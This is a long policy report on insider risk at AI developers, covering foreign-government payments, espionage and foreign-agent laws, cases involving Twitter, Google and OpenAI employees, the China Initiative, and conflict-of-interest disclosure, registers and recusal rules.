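A foreign government can pay more for a secret than any company would, because it does not have to earn the money back. It can also offer an insider a senior post in a national AI programme, or favourable treatment for relatives who still live in the country. It can threaten those relatives too, so an insider may cooperate without being paid.

Some states hide their payments. When the US Justice Department announced charges against two Chinese nationals accused of trying to recruit American service members, the FBI's director said they had used dead drops to pay their sources. A state can also shelter the recipient afterwards. Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that the United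 States and Saudi Arabia have no extradition treaty.

The employer may be courting the same government. Bloomberg's *Twitter Spy Trial Exposes Betrayal of Saudi Arabia Dissidents* (2022) describes how Twitter cultivated Saudi leaders to increase the use of its platform. AI developers have similar relationships. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI, and the two companies plan to build a large data centre in the kingdom. If an employee's job is to be friendly with a government's officials, she and her manager may not notice when one of them starts doing her private favours.

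An employer's approval does not make every arrangement with a foreign government lawful. If a developer approves of an engineer taking orders from a foreign ministry, there may be no commercial bribery, but American law can still require the engineer to notify the US government.

### The offences

Section 951 of the US criminal code makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. An agent is someone who agrees to operate under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. Diplomats and people engaged in a legal commercial transaction are exempt. In *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held that acting in parallel with a government's interests is not enough to make someone its agent. An engineer who writes an article that helps a government she admires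 is not its agent, but she could become one by agreeing to an official's request to collect a list of names, even without pay.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) mainly concerns political influence. It requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose what the principal pays them. The principal can be a government, party, company or individual. FARA exempts private, non-political commerce and genuine scientific work. It would matter to a safety researcher paid by a foreign ministry to lobby Congress about chip exports, but probably not to an engineer who sells the same ministry a training method. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and section 951 only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made the researcher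 less likely to be prosecuted.

Economic espionage, under section 1831, is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls or sponsors. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Section 1832 covers the theft of trade secrets for anyone else's economic benefit, with a maximum of ten years. To convict under section 1831, prosecutors must prove that knowledge or intent, often from the defendant's dealings with companies that may or may not have been close to the government.

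Section 17 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain, accept or keep a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service if the recipient knows, or reasonably ought to know, where it came from. The prosecution does not have to prove that the recipient did or promised anything in return. The Act excludes reasonable payment for lawful goods and services, such as catering for an embassy party. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, or ten for only agreeing to accept a benefit.

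| Offence | Is a payment necessary? | What else must prosecutors prove? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as an unregistered agent (section 951) | No | An agreement to act under a foreign government's direction or control, and an act in the United States without notice |
| Failing to register under FARA | No | Political, publicity or similar work for a foreign principal, and a wilful failure to register |
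| Economic espionage (section 1831) | No | Theft of a trade secret, and knowledge or intent that a foreign government would benefit |
| Taking a benefit from a foreign intelligence service (UK, section 17) | Yes, or some other material benefit | That the benefit came from an intelligence service, and that the recipient knew or should have known |

A payment is only evidence of the three American offences, though often good evidence, because foreign officials rarely pay people large sums for no reason. The British offence is easier to prove once investigators have traced the money, but tracing it to an intelligence service could be very hard. The offence would not cover a consulting fee from a state-owned AI company unless an intelligence service was behind the fee. If the consultant passed on trade secrets, prosecutors could use another section of the same Act.

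### Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter

Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. According to prosecutors, he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who posted on Twitter. The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reports that in return he received a watch worth $42,000 and two transfers of $100,000 each. Bloomberg puts the money at $300,000 in total. The prosecutor told jurors that the watch came first and that Abouammo's contact gave him "a shopping list" of users to follow.

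When FBI agents visited Abouammo at his home in Seattle in 2018, he said the payments were for consulting. They asked for proof, and prosecutors say he then made a false invoice and emailed it to them.

A San Francisco jury convicted the former Twitter employee in August 2022. The US Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* lists fraud, conspiracy, obstruction and foreign-agent charges. The fraud included honest-services fraud, which requires a bribe or kickback, so the same payments supported both that charge and the allegation that he worked for a foreign government. The judge initially sentenced him to three and a half years, and he left prison in June 2025.

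A year later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one conviction, for falsifying a document. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS- Venue in White-Collar Case Tied to Proscribed Conduct, Not Intended Effects* explains that the crime consists only of the falsification, which took place in Seattle, so prosecutors could not try him in San Francisco just because the investigation was there. The ruling did not affect the other convictions, including the one under section 951. It complicates cases against technology workers who live far from their employer's headquarters, because the government may need a separate trial for a document that one of them forged at home.

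Witnesses at sentencing said that at least one dissident had been detained and tortured, according to The National Law Review. Twitter may have suffered no financial loss it could measure, so New York's felony of commercial bribery, which requires economic harm to the employer, would have described the case poorly. The harm to people outside the company is the best reason to treat foreign governments as a distinct kind of payer, especially since AI developers hold records of users' private questions to a model.

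### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national and permanent US resident, was a software engineer at Google with access to information about the chips and software it uses to train large AI models. He began copying confidential files in May 2022. Around June, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, at a salary of about $14,800 a month, according to the 2024 indictment. In 2023 he founded another Chinese company, Zhisuan, and became its chief executive. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

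In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), an FBI official calls it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts. He ruled that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

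The dates seem to have weakened the prosecution's case. The most direct evidence of a link to the state was his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he proposed to help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard. He applied in late 2023, months after the period the judge considered. He could have stolen the files to start a company and only later sought government money, so the application does not show whom he meant to benefit when he took them.

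The trade-secret convictions survived, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge found the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network. Hess (2026) counts five sanctioned entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions don't depend on a criminal verdict, so the failure of the espionage counts didn't prevent them. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

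Google could have acted on Ding's undisclosed job at another AI company without proving anything about the Chinese government. His managers could have reviewed his access in 2022 if he had declared the job, and they could probably have dismissed him for the lie alone if he had denied it and they had found out.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

No court has yet decided whether the accusations in the OpenAI case are true. Alfozan, a Saudi national and permanent US resident, joined the company in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors accuse him of planting a recording device in a conference room where executives held confidential meetings. The only charge so far is intercepting oral communications with a device, or attempting to, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way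 ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) noted on 14 October that the published material alleged neither a motive nor direction by a foreign government. OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors made the Saudi allegations a few days later, in a filing asking the court to keep him in jail. They said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative. He replied "100", a common way of agreeing, to a message that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds that investigators reported a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and searches of an internal OpenAI tool for information about the company's meetings with Humain and a Saudi ministry.

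Prosecutors and the defence disagree about the travel of Alfozan's family. Alfozan had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia on 12 October for himself, his wife and their baby. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, prosecutors say the Saudi government originally paid for the wife's and child's tickets. After their original flight was cancelled, a member of the Saudi military allegedly booked them business-class seats to Qatar, and they left the day after the arrest. The defence says that this man is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem, and that she intends to come back.

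His lawyers also dispute that he was fleeing. His first lawyer, William Pernik, says in Kanchwala's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing* that his client booked the trip before the investigation began, for family and immigration reasons. The engineer had lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

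Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, citing a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear for trial. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover the bail and to refuse him travel documents. Tse thought a $1 million guarantee meant less if Alfozan could draw on much larger funds. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Judge Chhabria, who had presided over Ding's trial, doubted whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

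In November prosecutors acknowledged in court that they knew of no evidence of spying or trade-secret theft by Alfozan, or of his working for a foreign state. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." A prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This does not contradict the prosecutors' earlier statement, because an employee can hold confidential material without having stolen it.

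Prosecutors had opposed his release. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), relying on CNBC, reports that they complained that the defence had presumed their investigation was complete. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Why prosecutors could charge interception first

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally use a device to record a private conversation if no participant has agreed. Prosecutors do not need to find a payer, identify a trade secret or show why the defendant wanted the recording. In the October filing, they argued that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both. They can try to prove the charge with a device, security footage and audio files.

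A bribery charge would require a benefit linked to something Alfozan did or agreed to do. The known possible benefits are talk of a job in Saudi Arabia and the air tickets. Even if the Saudi government paid for the tickets, prosecutors would still have to connect them to the recordings. A section 951 charge would require evidence that he had agreed to act under Saudi direction or control, and a royal's attempt to hire him is not such an agreement. Economic espionage would require a stolen trade secret, as well as knowledge or intent about who would benefit.

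A narrow charge lets the state intervene quickly when somebody may be recording a developer's executives, but it also risks keeping a person in jail on suspicion of a much larger, uncharged crime. Alfozan spent more than six weeks in custody while officials spoke of national security. The judges' doubts were justified on the evidence prosecutors had presented, whatever a trial or later charges may show.

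### Talent programmes and federal research money

A foreign talent programme is a government scheme to recruit researchers, typically with a salary, laboratory funds or a title. China's Thousand Talents Plan is the best known. Joining one is not generally a crime in the United States, but applicants for federal research grants have to disclose it. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, known as NSPM-33, required the funding agencies to collect this information, along with details of other foreign appointments and support.

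The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires senior researchers on a federal grant to certify, when they apply and every year afterwards, that they do not belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme. Broadly, a programme is malign if its sponsor is connected with a country of concern (China, Iran, North Korea or Russia) or appears on certain government lists, and if the programme offers a benefit in return for something objectionable, such as transferring intellectual property without permission, recruiting other researchers or hiding the arrangement from an employer. The Act allows ordinary academic exchange, including conference talks and joint papers.

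These rules apply to few people at AI developers. A professor who advises a developer has to comply because of her university grants, and a developer's own researchers would have to if they led federally funded projects. An engineer whose company pays for all her work does not have to. Nothing in the reports of Ding's case suggests that a federal grant paid for his work at Google, so his application to the Shanghai programme would not have broken the rules. Saudi Arabia is not one of the four named countries, so a payment like Abouammo's could also fall outside the ban.

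### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, gave priority to prosecuting trade-secret theft and economic espionage for China's benefit. It came to include prosecutions of academics for leaving Chinese positions or funding off their grant forms.

Some cases supported the department's concerns. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to obtain GE Aviation's technology by arranging for one of its engineers to give a talk at a university in China for a stipend and travel expenses. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese family background, lied to investigators about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan, under which a university in Wuhan had agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month. Juries convicted both men in 2021.

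Other prosecutions failed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with hiding Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy, then dropped the case in January 2022, reportedly after learning that the department had not required him to disclose them. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to reach a verdict. Feng Tao of the University of Kansas was convicted on four counts in 2022, but the judge threw out three, and an appeal court reversed the last in 2024, after he had spent almost five years defending himself.

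*The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021), published by MIT Technology Review, identified 77 cases. Only 19 included charges under section 1831 or 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. The low conviction rate is partly due to pending cases and defendants who were out of reach abroad. It is harder to explain away the dropped cases against academics who were present and ready to contest the charges.

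When the department ended the initiative, Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said that genuine security concerns had driven its work. He accepted that the name and the grouping of cases had helped create a harmful perception that people with ties to China faced a lower standard of proof. Many researchers felt targeted. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried academics may have been more likely to answer, and hostility during the pandemic probably contributed, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the prosecutions. AI developers recruit heavily from this group, and losing such researchers would itself help foreign rivals.

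### Should rules follow the payment or the passport?

Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, 300 of them from countries that worry its security team, and a foreign state secretly pays one employee from this group and one from outside it. If the developer watches only the 300, it will find at most one of the two and put 299 honest people under suspicion. Abouammo and Lieber would both have been outside such a group because of their citizenship.

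A rule about payments applies to everybody and concerns what people choose to do, such as taking a foreign ministry's fee without declaring it, rather than where they were born. Investigators can also check whether someone was paid, whereas judgements about loyalty are mostly guesswork. The rule would have applied to Ding's outside job whether or not anyone could prove what he intended for China.

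The China Initiative poses a difficulty for this argument, because its cases against academics were largely about payments and affiliations. The disclosure rules applied to people of every nationality, but prosecutors looked for breaches connected with China, and most of the people they charged had family ties there. A neutral rule can therefore produce much the same result as suspicion based on nationality if officials read only some people's forms closely. Vague forms make this worse, since almost anyone with an international career has left something off one. Congress seems to have recognised part of the problem, as the CHIPS and Science Act requires agencies not to target people by race, ethnicity or national origin when they carry out its research-security rules.

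A payment rule also misses an insider who helps a government out of conviction, and one who gives in to threats against her parents. To help the second person, a developer needs her to come forward, which she is unlikely to do if her colleagues already suspect people from her country. The law also requires some distinctions by nationality. US export controls can treat showing certain technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. But they exempt permanent residents, so they would not have restricted what Google showed Ding or what OpenAI showed Alfozan on the basis of nationality.

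Payment rules are fairer than suspicion based on nationality if the employer asks everyone the same clear question, checks the answers in the same way and lets people correct honest mistakes. They are probably also more accurate, though no study has compared the two inside AI companies. An insider who is hiding a foreign government's money will still lie on the form, but if someone discovers the lie, the employer has grounds for dismissal without having to prove espionage.

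## Disclosure of outside interests

The effect of disclosing an outside interest depends mostly on who is told. Suppose a researcher at an AI developer owns shares in a start-up that sells safety-testing software. If she tells her employer, a manager can keep her out of decisions about buying the software, or ask her to sell the shares. If she mentions the shares in an article that praises the software, readers can discount her opinion, but they have no say over her job. If a public register lists the shares, a journalist can compare them with what she has said and done, and the prospect of embarrassment may deter her from buying them at all.

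These audiences also need different information. The employer needs to know how many shares a person holds, when she got them and what she promised in return. Readers need one clear sentence about the shares, close to the praise. The public needs records searchable by name, which are hard to justify for junior staff. A foreign intelligence service could also use a public list of engineers with large debts to decide whom to approach, so some facts should go only to the employer.

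### How a register works

Two American systems show most of the choices involved in running a register. One, set out in federal regulations (42 CFR 50), covers research funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The other covers brokerage firms, whose staff answer to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body.

| | Federally funded health research | Brokerage firms |
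|---|---|---|
| Who files | Anyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the research, whatever their title | Anyone registered with FINRA through the firm |
| What they report | Pay, shares, patent income and sponsored travel connected with their professional duties, including the interests of a spouse and dependent children | Outside jobs, directorships and other paid business activity |
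| Threshold | More than $5,000 from a listed company, counting a year's pay and current shares together; for an unlisted company, more than $5,000 in pay or any shares at all | No minimum for paid activity, but passive investments are exempt |
| When | On applying for a grant, every year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest | In writing, before the activity begins |
| Who reviews | An official of the institution, who must have a plan for managing any interest that could directly and significantly affect the research | The firm, which can set conditions or forbid the activity |
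| Sanctions | A review of past research for bias; the funder can suspend the grant | Discipline by the firm; fines, suspension or a ban from FINRA |

The brokerage column describes FINRA's Rule 3270 as it stood in March 2025, when FINRA proposed to merge it with a separate rule on private securities deals. Under the proposal, staff would have to report only investment-related activities to their firm, and not work such as refereeing football matches or tending bar. FINRA argued that reports about such work burdened firms and did little to protect investors.

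An AI developer could shorten its form in the same way by asking only about payers that sell to it, compete with it, invest in it, or are trying to influence its policies or the laws that apply to it. Foreign governments should count in any case. "AI-related" would be the wrong test because a campaign group, or a landowner who hopes to lease a site for a data centre, may want something from the developer without doing any work on AI.

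The treatment of unlisted shares matters a great deal in this industry because options in a young company often have no reliable price, and an engineer could honestly value them at zero. The health research rules avoid disputes over value by counting any shares in an unlisted company. The brokerage rules, by contrast, exempt passive investments, so an engineer who quietly bought a stake in a supplier would not have to disclose it.

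Both models have gaps. The research rules cover no relatives beyond spouses and dependent children, so the manager whose brother bids for a data-centre contract would have nothing to report under them. Neither model clearly covers loans or gifts. The financial disclosure forms that senior US officials file cover gifts and most debts above $10,000, and a developer could ask the same questions of staff who choose suppliers or have access to model weights.

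Someone outside the filer's team, with a current list of bidders and suppliers, should review each form and reply in writing, so that both sides know whether the employer has consented. Sanctions should differ for late and false forms, since people will hesitate to correct an honest mistake if they expect to be dismissed for it.

Disclosure rules can fail when someone lies, as Michael Kail did about his work for a vendor despite Netflix's rules. A developer can depend less on one person's honesty by requiring each supplier to report what it has paid or promised to the developer's staff, contractors and advisers. Anyone hiding a payment would then need the supplier to lie too.

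### What a stock-market listing makes public

A developer that lists its shares in the United States must publish some of this information. Item 404 of Regulation S-K, part of the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules, covers transactions above $120,000 in which the company takes part and a "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and the immediate families of all three groups. If a developer pays $5 million to a construction firm owned by a director's sister, it must name the director, describe the sister's interest and give the amounts. In a company's first registration statement, these disclosures generally cover three financial years. The company must also describe how it reviews and approves such transactions.

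Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have filed under these rules for years. xAI and Anthropic followed in 2026, xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February. SpaceX first filed confidentially on 1 April, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports, then publicly on 20 May, and its shares were listed in June. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

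SpaceX disclosed large related-party deals in its filing. The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) describes equipment leases between subsidiaries linked to xAI and Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. According to Business Reporter, the three leases total about $20.2 billion and are all guaranteed by SpaceX or its affiliates, and the related debt was about $9 billion on 31 March. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2025 xAI bought $506 million worth of goods and services from Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, and SpaceX bought $144 million worth, up from $4 million the year before.

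Investors can use these figures to see which deals to ask about, but the figures do not show that anyone acted improperly. Valor may have offered the best terms available, and Item 404 does not require a company to prove that it paid a fair price.

The conflict remained after SpaceX disclosed it. In its amended filing of June 2026, SpaceX said it expected Gracias to join the board committee that reviews executives' pay and recommends new directors. Nasdaq normally requires members of such a committee to be independent. SpaceX planned to use an exemption for companies in which one person or group controls most of the votes, and it named only the other two expected members as independent. Under its charter, SpaceX also gives up its claim to certain business opportunities that come to Musk and some directors, who need not offer them to the company first. Investors could read all of this before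 buying shares, but public shareholders could not outvote Musk if they disliked it.

Anthropic's filing shows in detail what the company itself pays its leaders. Financial Express lists a $17.96 million package for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025, including $2.75 million for personal security and $97,055 for private flights. Outside payments to other staff are much less visible. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Item 404 applies to the executive officers among them, but not to an ordinary researcher unless she is related to someone it covers.

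The rule has gaps even for senior executives. Owning shares in a supplier does not by itself give an executive a reportable interest if the executive and any other related persons together own less than 10% of it. Kail's options on about 0.25% of Platfora would have been far below that limit, but the exemption would not have covered the percentages he took from two other vendors' billings. As head of IT operations, he might not have counted as an executive officer.

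Item 404 also applies only when the company is a party to the transaction. If a rival paid an Anthropic director for advice, or a campaign group paid her to support a bill, the rule would not require Anthropic to report the payment. The rule was designed to protect shareholders from insiders who do business with their own company, and it is much less useful for finding out who might be influencing a judgement about safety.

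A stock market listing may increase the number of outside interests. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Some will presumably invest the money in start-ups run by friends and former colleagues, which may later want Anthropic as a customer. Most of those investments would appear only in an internal register.

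### What developers have published about their own rules

Nasdaq requires listed companies to have a public code of conduct for directors, officers and employees, and to disclose any waiver given to a director or executive officer. Waivers for other employees, such as engineers or purchasing managers, can stay private. Anthropic must now comply with this requirement. SpaceX said in its June filing that its board would adopt such a code as part of the share offering and that it expected to publish waivers on its website. The planned code would not cover outside contractors and advisers, so SpaceX would need to put equivalent terms in their contracts.

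Alphabet and Meta publish codes that deal with conflicts of interest. Google's code covers personal investments, outside work, business opportunities discovered through the job, dealings with relatives, and gifts. Outsiders cannot learn from such a code how many people declared an interest or what their managers did about it. A developer could publish yearly totals of declarations, refusals and reassignments without naming anybody.

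OpenAI has disclosed less. Its 2018 charter promises to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" that could compromise broad benefit. For years it said in its tax filings that the public could request its conflict-of-interest rules. When a reporter did so, OpenAI replied that its disclosure policy had changed and supplied only a limited financial statement, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024). In March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. The announcement did not include the policy's text, so readers could not tell what had been weak or whether the changes would affect Altman, a chief executive with many outside holdings.

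### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure comes from an experiment with jars of coins, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore recruited 147 students as either advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. The advisers could study the jars up close, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a figure to the estimators.

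All the estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one version the advisers did too. In the other two the advisers earned more if the estimators guessed too high, and the researchers told the estimators this in only one of them.

| What the advisers were paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
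| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led the estimators to discount the advice more. But the advisers raised their suggestions by $4, which outweighed the larger discount, and the average guess rose by $1.33. Estimators who knew about the conflict earned less than those who did not, while their advisers earned more.

Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount her figure may inflate it to compensate, and she may feel freer to exaggerate once they have been warned. At an AI developer, a consultant who begins a meeting by saying "I own shares in this supplier" might then praise the supplier more strongly than if she had not mentioned the shares.

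However, the experiment is a poor match for most work at a developer. The advisers were students dealing with strangers for an afternoon. Nobody could dismiss them, they had no professional reputation to protect, and they could not turn down the payment that created the conflict.

Later experiments changed some of these conditions. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them refused when they knew they would have to disclose it, apparently because they wanted to be able to report that they had none. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) let the people receiving advice penalise a biased adviser, and found that disclosure combined with this threat reduced exaggeration. Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased where advisers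 understood that the client's interests came first, as in medicine, and more biased where that norm was weak.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who were told of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more obliged to follow it. They did not want to seem to accuse the adviser of bias, or to deny her the benefit she had disclosed. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from somebody else, or when people could decide in private. A junior engineer may find it awkward to argue against a supplier after a famous adviser declares his shares in it. She will find it easier if the register is sent round before the meeting and the engineers submit their scores separately.

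These experiments suggest that it is better to report an interest early, to someone with authority, than to announce it when giving advice. They also suggest that much of the benefit of disclosure comes from discouraging people from taking the payment at all. It is unknown how large these effects would be among well-paid professionals, since the sums at stake in the laboratory were small.

### Payments to American doctors

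The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act, passed in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to doctors. The government has published the reports in a searchable database, Open Payments, since September 2014. The law covers consulting fees, meals, travel, research funding and ownership interests, among other things. The reporting thresholds are low. Originally, a company could leave out a payment under $10 unless its payments to that doctor exceeded $100 in the year.

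The payer files the report, so a doctor cannot hide a fee by leaving a form blank. The doctor can check the report and dispute it. Companies that fail to report face fines, which are much higher if they did so knowingly.

Few patients use the information. In *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments* (2017), Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed American adults in autumn 2014, just as the database opened. About 65% of the patients they could match to a doctor had seen one who had received an industry payment in the past year, but only 5% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had. The low figure is not surprising so early, but a follow-up two years later found that people were no more likely to know about their own doctor, although more of them knew the information was available.

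Disclosure seems to have had only a small effect on industry payments to doctors. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda, 2021) estimated that it reduced monthly payments by 2% on average. Payments rose significantly for 14% of the drug-doctor pairs in the study. The fall was smaller among doctors who had previously received the most money, the group reformers would most want to affect.

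There is some evidence that doctors changed their prescribing. *Let the Sunshine In* (2020), by the same three researchers, examined an earlier Massachusetts law by comparing doctors near the state's borders with those just across them. Prescriptions fell in Massachusetts for all three classes of drug studied. The law also restricted some gifts, though, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline.

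Public registers have been more useful to investigators than to patients. In 2018 *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that José Baselga, chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had failed to disclose in many of his research articles millions of dollars in payments from health companies. Reporters could compare the articles with the payments the companies had reported. Baselga said the omissions were unintentional and resigned within days.

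Disclosure may reduce trust in people who have no outside income. Kanter and colleagues (2019) found that the national database was associated with lower trust in doctors, including among patients who did not know whether their own doctor had received payments. A public register of AI researchers' outside income might similarly harm the reputation of researchers who have none.

No equivalent law requires chip makers, cloud companies or investors to report what they pay to an AI developer's staff. Such a law would be harder to write than the one for medicine, where drug companies are easy to identify and every doctor has a licence number. Even without a law, a developer can ask its own suppliers, who have the most to gain from its purchasing decisions, to report these payments.

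### Does the argument for disclosure hold at an AI developer?

Disclosure protects a decision only if the person reports the interest, the audience understands what it means, and the audience can act on it. Insiders differ in which of these conditions is likely to be missing.

When employees are asked to disclose outside interests to their employer, the difficulty is getting them to do it. An honest engineer will usually fill in a clear form, because she has a good job to lose and little reason to hide a small shareholding. An engineer who is taking a kickback will not, and neither will one who is secretly running another company, as prosecutors said Linwei Ding was while at Google. Once an interest is disclosed, the employer can fairly easily understand it and act on it. A compliance officer may not see why an interest in a small software firm matters to a training project, but the engineer's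 manager can explain it, and the developer can move her to other work. The main risk is that nobody will want to move her if she is the only person who understands the system.

A contractor's disclosure may never reach the developer. A labeller fills in the vendor's form, if there is one, and the vendor has its own reasons for not reporting staff who also work for a competitor. Labellers may not know which developer will use their ratings, in which case they cannot say whether a second job creates a conflict. Somebody who knows both the developer and the second job can easily understand the interest. The developer can then ask for a different worker, but this discourages honesty because the labeller may lose the project and get nothing in return. A vendor that moved people to another project at the same pay would probably receive more truthful answers.

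Advisers are often used to declaring interests. A professor with a federal grant may already file a disclosure form with her university, along with separate declarations about foreign talent programmes. But the developer does not receive the university's form, and each institution may assume that the other is handling any conflict. Her interests are also harder to interpret. If she has consulted for four AI companies, holds options in a fifth and hopes for a research gift from a sixth, even a careful reader will struggle to tell which way her advice is biased, let alone by how much. The estimators in the coin-jar experiment knew exactly how their advisers were paid and still could not correct for the resulting bias.

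What people can do about a disclosed interest depends on who they are. A developer's board can ask another expert. Legislators who hear the professor testify can call another witness if they learn about her interests in time. A member of the public who reads her assessment of an unreleased model cannot repeat the tests, so learning about her shares gives him a reason to doubt the assessment but no way to check it. An assessment by someone without shares would serve him better.

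## Recusal and divestment

Once an employer knows about an outside interest, it can ask the person to stay out of decisions the interest could affect (recusal) or give up the interest (divestment). If an engineer who owns shares in a chip supplier recuses herself, a colleague picks the chips, but she still profits if the supplier wins the order. If she sells the shares, she can pick the chips herself.

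Recusal and divestment both leave some sources of bias in place. When an employee recuses herself from choosing a supplier, her colleagues may still know which one she hopes will win. Selling her shares in that supplier doesn't end a friendship with its founders or a hope of working for them later.

### The federal rule

Section 208 of the US criminal code governs recusal in the federal executive branch. An employee commits a crime if she takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that she knows would affect her own financial interest. Taking part includes giving advice or making a recommendation, so an official who recommends a bidder and leaves before the vote may already have broken the rule. The rule also covers the financial interests of her spouse and minor children, of any organisation she serves as a director or employee, and of anyone she is negotiating with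 about a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if she acted wilfully.

Whoever appointed an official can give her a written waiver in advance to work on a matter despite a financial interest, if she has disclosed the interest and they judge it too small to be likely to affect her work. The test is looser for outside experts on federal advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. General regulations also exempt some small holdings. For example, an official can work on a contract with a listed company if her family's shares in the companies involved are worth no more than $15,000. That exemption does not cover shares in an unlisted start-up, however few she has.

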